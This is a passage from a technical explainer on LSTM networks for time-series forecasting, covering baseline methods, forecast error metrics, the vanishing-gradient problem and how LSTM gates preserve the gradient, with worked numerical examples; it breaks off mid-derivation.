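# Long short-term memory networks for time-series forecasting: how gating works and how LSTMs compare with the alternatives

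## What does it mean to forecast with a recurrent network, and how are forecasts scored?

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a type of recurrent neural network. Recurrent networks read sequential data, such as text, speech or hourly river-gauge readings, one step at a time and carry a set of numbers, called the state, from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM design in 1997 because earlier recurrent networks had trouble learning from anything many steps in the past. Forecasters later adopted it for retail demand, electricity load and streamflow, where it competes with much older statistical methods and, more recently, with large models pretrained on many thousands of series. Comparing these methods requires a shared forecasting task and a shared measure of error.

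### The task and the standard methods

A time series is a run of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals. The forecaster has the values $x_1$ to $x_T$ and wants the next $H$ of them. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, write the problem as

$$\{x_{T+1},\dots,x_{T+H}\} = F(x_1,\dots,x_T) + \epsilon,$$

where $F$ is the function to find and $\epsilon$ its error. $T$ is the forecast origin, $H$ the horizon, and the value $k$ steps back is lag $k$. Often there are also covariates, other variables that help to predict the target. The forecaster knows some of them in advance (public holidays, planned promotions) and others, such as measured rainfall, only up to the origin.

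The network can output either a point forecast, which is one number per future step, or a set of quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten. A shop that wants to avoid empty shelves orders enough stock to cover a high quantile of demand and has little use for the middle of the range.

The simplest method, the naive forecast, repeats the last value. It can be hard to beat. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that no method has any real advantage over it on a random walk, where each value is the last one plus unpredictable noise. For data with a season of $m$ steps (12 for monthly data, 7 for daily data with a weekly pattern), the usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters to fit and repeats the value from one season earlier. For example, the forecast for next January is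 last January's value.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running level and corrects it a little with each observation:

$$l_t = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad 0<a<1.$$

With $a = 0.3$, the latest value has weight 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147, and so on. The forecast for every future step is the final level $l_T$. The wider ETS family adds similar recursions for trend and seasonality.

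ARIMA, the other standard family, first replaces the series with its step-to-step changes, repeating this differencing until the level no longer drifts. It then predicts the next change as a weighted sum of recent changes (the autoregressive part) and recent forecast errors (the moving-average part). Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir object to papers that credit ARIMA with a special ability to handle drifting series, because differencing is a preprocessing step that can also be used with a neural network.

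### From a window to a state

The oldest way to forecast with a neural network is to cut the series into windows. A feed-forward network receives, say, the last 12 monthly values and predicts the next one. Nothing carries over between windows, so a value from 13 months before the forecast month has no influence on the forecast unless the window is longer.

A recurrent network receives the values one by one and updates its state at each step. In the plain RNN, also called the Elman network, the update is

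$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state, a vector of perhaps 20 to 50 numbers. The matrix $W$ determines how the old state affects the new one, $U$ does the same for the new observation, and $b$ is a constant offset. The function tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1. A weighted sum of the entries of $h_t$ gives the forecast. The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step, so the number of weights does not grow with the length of the series, and every past value can in principle affect the present state.

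If the state is a single number, with $W = 1-a$, $U = a$, $b = 0$ and no tanh, the equation above becomes the exponential smoothing equation. A statistician using exponential smoothing chooses the form of the update in advance and fits only $a$. Training a recurrent network has to find a useful update among a much larger set, which takes more data.

Training starts from random weights. The program runs the network through the series, compares each forecast with the value that followed, and adds up the errors. It then computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how much the total error would change if that weight moved slightly. Each state depends on the one before it, so this calculation, called backpropagation through time, runs from the last step to the first, multiplying at every step by the effect of one state on the next. These repeated multiplications tend to shrink the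 signal from distant observations. $W$ acts at every step, so its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all steps. An optimiser then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the error, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

### One model per series or one model for all

Forecasters have traditionally fitted ETS and ARIMA as local models, with a separate model for each series. A global model has one set of weights, trained on many series together, but it still forecasts each series from that series' own past. A global recurrent network shares its weights across all the series and keeps a separate state for each.

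One reason to pool series is that a single series often has too few observations to fit a network. A plain RNN with one input and 20 state entries has 440 weights in its update alone (400 in $W$ and 20 each in $U$ and $b$). The monthly series of the M3 forecasting competition, a standard test collection, have between 48 and 126 observations each in the version that Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara used. A network fitted to one of them would have several times more weights than observations and would memorise the noise. Together, the 1,428 series have at least 68,000 observations.

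Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, make the argument general with a standard bound from learning theory. If a method chooses its forecasting function from $C$ candidates on the basis of $N$ examples, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$E_{\text{new}} < E_{\text{training}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

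A local method picks one of $C$ functions for each of $K$ series, so there are $C^K$ possible combinations and $\log C$ becomes $K \log C$. Each added series therefore increases the data and the complexity proportionally, and the gap between training error and error on new data hardly narrows. With a global model, added series increase $N$ but not the complexity. A thousand separate smoothing models can therefore be more complex together than one network with thousands of weights. The bound assumes independent examples and the worst-case distribution of errors, so it explains the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size.

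Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function can reproduce any set of local forecasts, even for a mixed collection of series, because it takes each series as input and can respond differently to different histories. The proof requires the whole history as input. If two series agree in their last few values but differ further back, a global model whose memory covers only those values must give both the same forecast.

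Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulation in *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* They generated 1,000 series, each from its own random process in which the next value depended on only the previous two, and trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. Networks trained on one series each came close to the lowest possible error with an input of two values. The global network, trained on all the series, needed a far longer input to approach that error because it also had to infer which process had generated the input. Long memory is therefore useful to a global forecaster even when future values don't depend directly on the distant past.

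On real data, pooling usually helps, though not always. As a check on their networks, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara fitted the same linear regression on past values to six collections, both globally and locally. Without regularisation, the global version had the lower average percentage error on four of them. The gain was largest on Wikipedia page views (47.5 against 56.8) and small on the M3 series (14.4 against 14.9), while the local version was slightly better on tourism data and the M4 competition's monthly series. The size of the collection also limits how complex a global model can be. *Intermittent time series forecasting* (2026), a comparison on sparse demand data, found global models better than local ones at the upper quantiles as long as the architecture stayed simple. More complex global models also did well on the M5 retail collection, which is very large.

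### Scoring a point forecast

An average error in the units of the data is useless across series of different sizes, because an error of 10 is trivial for a product that sells thousands and terrible for one that sells five. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the average size of the forecast $\hat{x}$ and the outcome $x$:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{|x_{T+k}-\hat{x}_{T+k}|}{(|x_{T+k}|+|\hat{x}_{T+k}|)/2}.$$

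The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) ranges from 0 to 200%. Despite its name, it penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 80 gives an error of 22.2%, while a forecast of 120 gives 18.2%. When the outcome is near zero, even a tiny error can produce a very large percentage.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that the percentage and relative measures then in use became infinite or undefined on quite ordinary data, including monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error instead. It divides the forecast's average error by the average error that a naive forecast made on the training data. In the seasonal version,

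$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}|x_{T+k}-\hat{x}_{T+k}|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|x_t-x_{t-m}|}.$$

Take an invented quarterly series with two years of history and a network that forecasts the four quarters of the third year.

| Quarter | Year 1 | Year 2 (also the seasonal naive forecast) | Network's forecast | Year 3 outcome | Network's error | Seasonal naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
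| 1 | 100 | 110 | 118 | 121 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 140 | 150 | 163 | 158 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 180 | 200 | 212 | 218 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 120 | 128 | 138 | 134 | 4 | 6 |

The denominator of MASE is the mean change from year 1 to year 2, which is (10 + 10 + 20 + 8)/4 = 12. The network's mean error is 18/4 = 4.5, so its MASE is 4.5/12 = 0.375. Its sMAPE is 2.8%. The seasonal naive forecast has a mean error of 10.75 in year 3 and a MASE of 0.90.

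The baseline does not score exactly 1, because the denominator comes from the training years and the numerator from the test year. The mismatch is worse when the denominator uses the plain naive forecast one step ahead but the model forecasts 18 steps ahead. Values well above 1 are then common, and they do not prove that the model was less accurate than the naive forecast over the same 18 steps.

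The error measure also determines which forecast scores best. Forecasting the mean minimizes the average squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes the average absolute error. If a spare part sells nothing in most weeks, its median weekly sales are zero, so always forecasting zero can give an excellent MASE even though following that forecast would leave the part out of stock.

### Scoring a range, and skill

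Quantile loss handles forecasts of a range. For a forecast $\hat{x}$ of the quantile at level $q$ it is

$$L_q(x,\hat{x}) = \begin{cases} q\,(x-\hat{x}) & \text{if } x \ge \hat{x},\\ (1-q)\,(\hat{x}-x) & \text{if } x < \hat{x}.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the network had given 230 as the 0.9 quantile for the third quarter. The outcome of 218 is 12 below it, so the loss is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. If the outcome had been 12 above it, the loss would have been 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Because of this nine-to-one penalty, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. At $q = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error.

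The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, evaluates the whole predicted distribution. It equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. For a forecast given as random samples, it is the average distance from the samples to the outcome minus half the average distance between two samples drawn independently. With samples of 210 and 220 and an outcome of 218, the CRPS is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Samples of 190 and 240 also straddle the outcome, but they score 12.5 because the CRPS penalises unnecessary width. If all samples coincide, the CRPS is the absolute error. The quantile loss and the CRPS usually evaluate each future step separately, so a forecast can score well even if it misrepresents how one day's error carries into the next.

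Skill compares a model's error, on any of these measures, with a baseline's error on the same test data. It equals one minus the model's error divided by the baseline's error. In the quarterly example, the network's skill over the seasonal naive forecast is 1 − 4.5/10.75, or 58%. Zero would mean no improvement over that forecast, and a negative value would mean that repeating last year's values would have been more accurate.

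Benchmarks average such ratios over many tasks. GIFT-Eval, a public collection of 97 forecasting tasks, uses the geometric mean, so a task with twice the baseline's error and another with half of it cancel out. In results that Chen and Wang compiled in July 2026 for *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), automatic ARIMA had a quantile-loss ratio of 0.912, a skill of about 9%. A newer benchmark of 100 tasks, *fev-bench* (2025), reports skill in MASE and in a scaled quantile loss. One version of the pretrained model in *$t_0$* (2026) had a skill of 46.7% on this benchmark, so its typical error was a little over half that of the seasonal naive forecast. Its win rate was 78.8%, meaning that it had the lower error in 78.8% of task-by-task pairings with other models. A win rate depends on which other models are in the table and doesn't measure the margin, so skill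 is the better guide to how much accuracy a forecaster would gain by switching.

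## Why do plain recurrent networks fail to learn from distant observations?

Hourly electricity load usually follows a weekly cycle. Demand at 8 a.m. on a Monday is closer to demand at 8 a.m. the previous Monday than to Sunday's, so one of the most useful values for the forecast lies 168 steps back. A plain RNN could carry that value forward in its state for a week, but training rarely finds weights that do this, because the part of the gradient that relates to such an old observation is usually either negligible or enormous.

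### A product of 168 matrices

The Jacobian of a step is the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. For the plain RNN, $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$, it is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = D_t W, \qquad D_t = \text{diag}(1 - h_t^2),$$

because the slope of tanh is one minus the square of its output. The diagonal matrix $D_t$ has one entry per unit of the state. The entry is 1 when the unit's output is 0, and close to 0 when the unit is saturated, with an output near 1 or −1. By the chain rule, the effect of an early state $h_k$ on a later state $h_t$ is a product of $t-k$ Jacobians:

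$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = D_t W \, D_{t-1} W \cdots D_{k+1} W.$$

The norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. Call this value $\sigma$ for $W$. No entry of $D_t$ exceeds 1, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} \right\| \le \sigma^{\,t-k}.$$

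If $\sigma$ is below 1, the effect of $h_k$ shrinks exponentially, whatever the data. *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) gives the condition as $\sigma < 1/\gamma$ for an activation function whose slope never exceeds $\gamma$. The logistic sigmoid has a maximum slope of 1/4, so its threshold is 4.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) uses the largest eigenvalue of $W$ instead of $\sigma$, which is correct for a linear network but not for a nonlinear one. For example, if $W$ has the rows (2, −2) and (2, −2), its eigenvalues are all zero, but a small change in the first unit still doubles at every step when that unit is near zero and the second is saturated.

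A $\sigma$ above 1 makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because saturated units reduce the product. In a single-unit network with recurrent weight $w$, the factor per step is $w(1-h_t^2)$. With $w = 1.2$ and outputs of ±0.5, this is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, so the signal shrinks even though the weight is above 1. A larger network can shrink the signal in some directions and amplify it in others. The table gives the size of the signal after a day and after a week for several constant factors.

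| Factor per step | After 24 steps | After 168 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.00000002 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 1.01 | 1.27 | 5.3 |
| 1.1 | 9.8 | 9,000,000 |

For last week's value to have a moderate influence on training, the average factor has to stay within about one per cent of 1.

### Recent hours dominate the gradient

The term "vanishing gradient" suggests that the whole gradient becomes small, which is usually not what happens. The gradient of the error $E_t$ with respect to $W$ is a sum over all earlier steps:

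$$\frac{\partial E_t}{\partial W} = \sum_{k \le t} \frac{\partial E_t}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial W}.$$

The last factor is the immediate effect of $W$ at step $k$, ignoring its effect on earlier states. Suppose this effect is the same size at every hourly step and the signal is multiplied by 0.9 for each step back in time. The contributions are then 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and they add up to 10. The most recent 24 hours supply 92% of the total, while the hour 168 steps back supplies two billionths. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network training, adding 0.00000002 to 1 gives exactly 1. Training still reduces the network's error, but the network learns mostly from the past day and hardly at all from observations a week old.

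Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. Schmidhuber, his supervisor, recalls in a lecture for Serious Science, *Long Short-Term Memory*, that the thesis already contained the first idea behind the LSTM. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, outline the analysis in English. For a network of $n$ logistic units whose weights are all smaller than $w_{\max}$ in absolute value, an error that travels back $q$ steps from one unit to another changes by a factor of at most

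$$n \left( \frac{n\,w_{\max}}{4} \right)^{q}.$$

With 20 units, the error signal is certain to decay exponentially if every weight is below 0.2, and training normally begins with small weights. Larger initial weights generally do not help, because they saturate the units, and the slope of the activation function then falls faster than the weights grow. A higher learning rate generally does not help either, because it multiplies the recent and distant contributions equally.

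Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, reports that the difficulty appears even at short gaps. Each training sequence began with one of two symbols, continued with a fixed run of other symbols and ended by repeating the first. The network had to predict every next symbol, but only the last prediction required memory. Real-time recurrent learning, which computes the same gradient as backpropagation through time but works forwards, succeeded in 78% of trials at a gap of 4 steps with a learning rate of 1, and in 22% with a rate of 10. At a gap of 10 steps, it failed in every trial, even after five million sequences. Backpropagation through time failed in every trial at 100 steps, the only gap listed for it.

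### Reliable storage makes the gradient vanish

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) proved in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that, for a broad class of memories, making the memory reliable conflicts with letting the gradient pass during training.

The simplest case is a single tanh unit that feeds back into itself with a weight $w$ above 1. Without input, its output settles at one of two stable values, which are about ±0.66 for $w = 1.2$. The unit can therefore store one bit, the sign of its output, and small random inputs cannot flip it. But at ±0.66, each step back in time multiplies the gradient by 1.2 × (1 − 0.66²), or about 0.68, so over 168 steps it shrinks to less than $10^{-28}$ of its original size. This happens because the gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance in the past, and the unit's updates shrink such disturbances. Bengio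 and colleagues' theorem extends this result to any state that stays robustly near a hyperbolic attractor, meaning a set of states towards which all small deviations shrink. Outside the region where deviations shrink, the gradient can survive, but noise can also grow until it destroys the stored information.

In one test, the one-unit network had to learn to hold a sign, set by its first three inputs, through random noise until step 20. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the initial $w$ was small. In a second test, with $w$ starting at 1.25 and only the first inputs left to learn, success became very rare as the sequences grew longer.

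Training is harder still when a network must both detect an event and store it. Until the storing part works, the detecting part has almost no influence on later errors, so it receives no useful gradient. Once the storing part is reliable, the gradient vanishes before it reaches the detecting part.

The theorem applies less directly to the load forecast, where the state has to retain a quantity rather than one of two values. An update that pulls all nearby states together would erase the difference between a load of 900 megawatts and one of 950, so the forecasting model needs a state that changes slowly without settling at a fixed value.

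Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as dependencies get longer, not that it is bound to fail. Johnston, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the problem of learning long term dependencies*, trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks and found evidence against the common belief that networks with vanishing or exploding gradients learn long dependencies poorly. Their networks could learn dynamics that don't correspond to hyperbolic attractors, and the learning rate strongly affected whether they learned long dependencies. This is compatible with Hochreiter's point about the ratio of contributions, because his point holds for a fixed set of weights, while the learning rate changes which weights training reaches and therefore the Jacobians. The bounds therefore identify an obstacle to learning but don't predict whether a particular training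 run will succeed.

### Clipping stops explosions only

When the factor per step is above 1, the oldest contributions dominate, and a single update can ruin the weights. Pascanu and colleagues explain why using a linear network with one unit and no input, in which $h_t = w^t h_0$. The slope with respect to $w$ is $t\,w^{t-1} h_0$, and when it explodes, so does the curvature, $t(t-1)\,w^{t-2} h_0$. At $w = 1.1$ and $t = 168$, moving $w$ by 0.01 changes the slope more than fourfold. The error surface therefore has a steep wall, and an update proportional to the slope there moves the weights far outside the region where that slope is a useful approximation.

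Their remedy, gradient clipping, limits the length of the gradient $g$ to a threshold $\theta$:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{\theta}{\|g\|}\,g \quad \text{if } \|g\| \ge \theta.$$

Clipping with a threshold of 6 makes a gradient of length 9 million 1.5 million times shorter and keeps its direction. It takes almost no computation. But it scales every contribution equally, so a distant hour that supplied two billionths of the gradient before clipping still supplies two billionths afterward.

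Pascanu and colleagues found the same limit in their experiments. In one task, a symbol A or B appeared near the start of a long sequence and another near the middle, among irrelevant symbols, and the network had to report the two symbols in order at the end. Clipping raised the success rate on short sequences, but beyond 20 steps training failed with or without it. They then added a penalty for any step at which the error signal grew or shrank on its way back. With both clipping and this penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

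On real data the penalty helped much less. On one collection of folk tunes, clipping reduced the test error (the negative log-likelihood per time step) from 3.80 to 3.48, and adding the penalty reduced it only to 3.46. Pascanu and colleagues found it useful to weaken the penalty during training on such data, because it seemed to favour long-range patterns at the expense of short-range ones.

### Holding the factor at 1

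Another approach is to start training with an orthogonal $W$. All its singular values are 1, so multiplying by it neither stretches nor shrinks the signal. This removes one cause of shrinkage, but the slope of tanh is still below 1 except at zero, and training soon changes $W$ so that it is no longer orthogonal.

*Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes a stricter version that keeps the matrix unitary, the complex-number equivalent of orthogonal, throughout training. The models were tested on adding two marked numbers from a long sequence. At the start of training, the gradient passed back perfectly through the unitary network but vanished exponentially in every other model. After 100 training iterations, it was vanishing in every model, though least in the unitary network.

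In *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units*, Le, Jaitly and Hinton (2015) replaced tanh with the function $\max(0, x)$, whose slope is exactly 1 for positive values, and initialized $W$ as the identity matrix. Without input, such a network at first copies its state from step to step. Its results were comparable to an LSTM's on four benchmarks. But training can move $W$ away from the identity matrix, and $\max(0, x)$ has no upper limit, so gradients can explode more easily than with a saturating function.

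Even a factor that stays close to 1 leaves a difficulty. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call it the curse of memory. They analyse the linear update $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$ with $\lambda$ below 1, where the signal cannot explode on its way back. If the inputs are unpredictable and have a variance of 1, the mean squared sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{d h_t}{d\lambda}\right)^{2}\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

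This is about 264 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 251,000 at $\lambda = 0.99$. The same $\lambda$ acts at every step, so when the memory is long, the effects of changing $\lambda$ accumulate over many steps. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the weight on the value from 168 steps ago from 18% to 43%. An optimiser therefore needs to make very small updates in the region where the memory is long enough to be useful. Positive correlation between successive inputs, which is normal in hourly load, increases the sensitivity further. Orthogonal matrices do not solve this problem, because they keep the signal's length constant but can leave the state just as sensitive to the weights.

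Zucchet and Orvieto tested the idea by training networks to imitate randomly generated linear networks with long memories. A linear network in which every unit fed every other did much worse than a linear recurrent unit (LRU), in which each unit feeds only itself, even though the LRU had a tenth of the parameters. Most of the gap closed when they restricted the first network's recurrent weight matrix to small blocks along its diagonal. The sensitivity was then concentrated in a few weights, so the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, could take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest. In the full matrix, nearly every weight affected every memory, so all the steps had to be small.

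The analysis assumes a linear recurrence without cross-connections and covers training, not accuracy on new data. It only approximates gated networks. Still, at the start of training on a language task, the gradients of GRUs stayed steady in size as the memory lengthened, and preliminary tests with LSTMs showed the same trend.

### Shortening the path

*Revisiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (DiPietro, Navab and Hager, 2017) describes gates as a way to bring the base of the exponential decay closer to 1, and direct connections from earlier steps as a way to bring the exponent closer to 0. For example, if each state also receives the state from 24 hours before, a signal can cross a week in seven jumps. If each jump keeps 90% of the signal, 48% remains after the week.

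These skip connections over time add weights, which Hochreiter notes as a drawback of longer delays. In a network with 20 units, a separate matrix for each of the last 24 states would add 9,200 weights to the 400 already in $W$. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio (1995) instead gave different parts of the state different time scales, assuming that long-term dependencies are hierarchical.

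Truncated backpropagation also shortens the path, by stopping the backward calculation after a set number of steps, but it has a different purpose. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) lists it as a remedy for exploding gradients. With a limit of 100 steps, the gradient contains no contribution from a week ago.

The load forecast has a much simpler solution. At hour $t$, the forecaster can give the network both the current load $x_t$ and $x_{t-167}$, the load 168 hours before the next hour. The second value reaches the forecast without passing through any earlier state, so the 168-step product no longer matters for it. The seasonal naive forecast uses only this value. Bengio and colleagues recommended using prior knowledge of this kind wherever it exists because learning long dependencies is so hard.

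A lagged input gives the network only the value at one lag, which the forecaster has to know. This helps with daily, weekly and yearly cycles, which are common in business and energy data, but not when the gap varies. For example, a machine's output may depend on how many hours ago it was last overhauled. In such cases the network has to carry the information in its state.

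## How do the gates of an LSTM preserve the gradient?

In a plain RNN, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a full Jacobian at every time step. An LSTM has a second state vector, the cell state. Along the direct path through the cell state, backpropagation multiplies each unit's error signal at each step by only a single gate value, which can stay close to 1.

### A unit that copies its own value

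Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started with a single unit that feeds back into itself with weight $w$. Each step back in time multiplies its error signal by $\phi'(a)\,w$, where $a$ is the unit's total input and $\phi$ its activation function. The signal stays constant only if this product equals 1 for every $a$, so $\phi$ must be linear. They chose $\phi(a) = a$ and $w = 1$, an arrangement they named the constant error carousel. Without new input, the unit copies its value from one step to the next, and an error signal can travel back through it for any number of steps without changing size.

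Bengio, Simard and Frasconi proved that the gradient vanishes when a network stores information in attractors, which shrink small deviations in the state. The carousel avoids this by leaving deviations unchanged. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, note that the theorem does not depend on the architecture, so an LSTM that stored information in attractors would lose its gradient too. The drawback of the carousel is that it has no resistance to noise, because it adds up everything that reaches it.

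An ordinary input weight cannot filter out the noise. In the load forecast, a weight that lets in Monday's load at 8 a.m. also lets in the load at 9 a.m. and at every later hour. Training then pushes the weight up to store the first value and down to protect it from the rest. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, because it should be large when the forecast needs the stored value and small when that value would only disturb the forecast. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added two gates:

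$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the cell state, $\tilde c_t$ the candidate for new content and $h_t$ the output. The input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current observation and the previous outputs. When $i_t$ is near 0, almost nothing enters the cell, and when $o_t$ is near 0, almost nothing leaves it. (The original cell had rescaled logistic functions where modern versions have tanh.)

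### Artificial tasks with gaps of up to 1,000 steps

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the design on artificial sequences. In most of them, a long irrelevant stretch separated a few informative elements from the end. The table gives the shortest gap the network had to bridge and the average number of training sequences it needed to succeed.

| Task | Shortest gap (steps) | LSTM: sequences until success | Success rate of other methods |
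|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded Reber grammar | 9 | 8,440 to 39,740, depending on settings | Elman network 0%, recurrent cascade-correlation 50% |
| Recall the first symbol after a fixed run of others | 100 | 5,040 | Backpropagation through time 0%, sequence chunker 33% |
| The same with random symbols in between | 100 | 5,680 | 0% for both |
| Recall an early symbol after a random run of varying length | 1,000 | 49,000 | No comparison |
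| Add two marked numbers | 500 | 853,000 | No comparison |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 482,000 | No comparison |
| Report the order of two symbols | 30 | 31,390 | No comparison |

In the first task, a random walk through a diagram generates strings of letters, and the network has to remember the second letter to predict the second-to-last. The LSTM failed in only 2 of 150 trials. The sequence chunker, Schmidhuber's earlier two-network method, depends on predictable stretches in the input, so it failed once the symbols in between were random.

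Longer gaps alone added little to the training time. The LSTM needed 30,000 sequences with a gap of 50 steps and 49,000 with a gap of 1,000 steps when the number of different irrelevant symbols rose with the gap. With a gap of 1,000 steps but only 50 different symbols, it needed 203,000 because each symbol appeared more often and disturbed the weights more.

The competing methods were left out of the harder tasks because they had already failed at gaps of ten steps. They failed partly because of the training methods of the time, since plain RNNs trained with Pascanu and colleagues' penalty later learned the two-symbol task.

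Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also checked whether their tasks were too easy. Bengio and colleagues had used a task in which a network must remember a sign, positive or negative, through noise. Randomly guessing the weights solved it in 22 tries on average, so success on it is weak evidence that a learning method works well. Most of the LSTM's tasks required many weights or very precise ones, which made guessing infeasible. None of the LSTM's tasks used real data, and the 1996 version of the paper lists time-series prediction as future work.

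Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that networks trained by gradient descent are bad at counting steps exactly, and that an LSTM would need an additional counting mechanism to tell a signal 99 steps ago from one 100 steps ago. This matters for seasonal data. A weekly cycle in hourly data requires the value from exactly 168 steps back, which is another reason to supply that value as a lagged input.

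### The forget gate

The 1997 experiments reset the cell state to zero after every sequence, but an electricity meter produces one stream without marked ends. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) explain in *Learning to Forget* that the cell state may grow indefinitely in such a stream until the network breaks down. If each hour adds 0.1 on average, $c_t$ is 5 after 50 hours, the output of tanh is almost exactly 1, and its slope is 0.0002. The output then hardly responds to new content, and any error signal entering the cell is multiplied by 0.0002.

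Hochreiter and Schmidhuber countered this drift by starting the input gate at a low value, which slows the growth early in training. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins instead multiplied the old cell state by a third gate, the forget gate $f_t$. With a constant $f_t$ of 0.9, the same hourly additions of 0.1 level off at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and a gate near 0 erases the state at once. Gers and colleagues converted standard benchmark tasks into continual streams. They report that the LSTM with forget gates solved these versions easily, while every other algorithm failed, including the original LSTM.

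### One step through the modern cell

With $\sigma$ for the logistic sigmoid and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the modern cell is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f) &&\text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i) &&\text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o) &&\text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c) &&\text{(candidate)}\\
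c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t &&\text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) &&\text{(output)}
\end{aligned}$$

The candidate has the same form as the whole update of a plain RNN, and each of the three gates adds another set of weights of the same size. An LSTM with 20 units and one input therefore has 1,760 weights in its update, compared with 440 for the plain RNN.

This example uses a cell with one unit and the invented weights below. The previous cell state is 0.8 and the previous output gate is 0.6, so the previous output is 0.6 × tanh(0.8), or about 0.4. The new observation is 0.5 after scaling.

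| Part | Weight on previous output (0.4) | Weight on observation (0.5) | Offset | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | σ(1.4) = 0.802 |
| Input gate | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | σ(0.3) = 0.574 |
| Candidate | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | tanh(0.7) = 0.604 |
| Output gate | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | σ(0.5) = 0.622 |

The new cell state $c_t$ is 0.802 × 0.8 + 0.574 × 0.604 = 0.989. The cell has kept 80% of its old content and added 57% of the candidate. The new output $h_t$ is 0.622 × tanh(0.989) = 0.471. The forecast is a weighted sum of the outputs from all units. The network passes both $c_t$ and $h_t$ to the next step.

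### The direct path and the paths through the gates

If the gates and the candidate are held constant, the derivative of the cell state with respect to its previous value is simply

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t,$$

and over $k$ steps it is the product $f_t f_{t-1} \cdots f_{t-k+1}$, separately for each unit. Unlike the plain RNN's Jacobians, this product contains no weight matrix and no slope of tanh.

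But the gates and the candidate are not constant. They depend on $h_{t-1}$, which depends on $c_{t-1}$. For a single unit, the complete one-step derivative is

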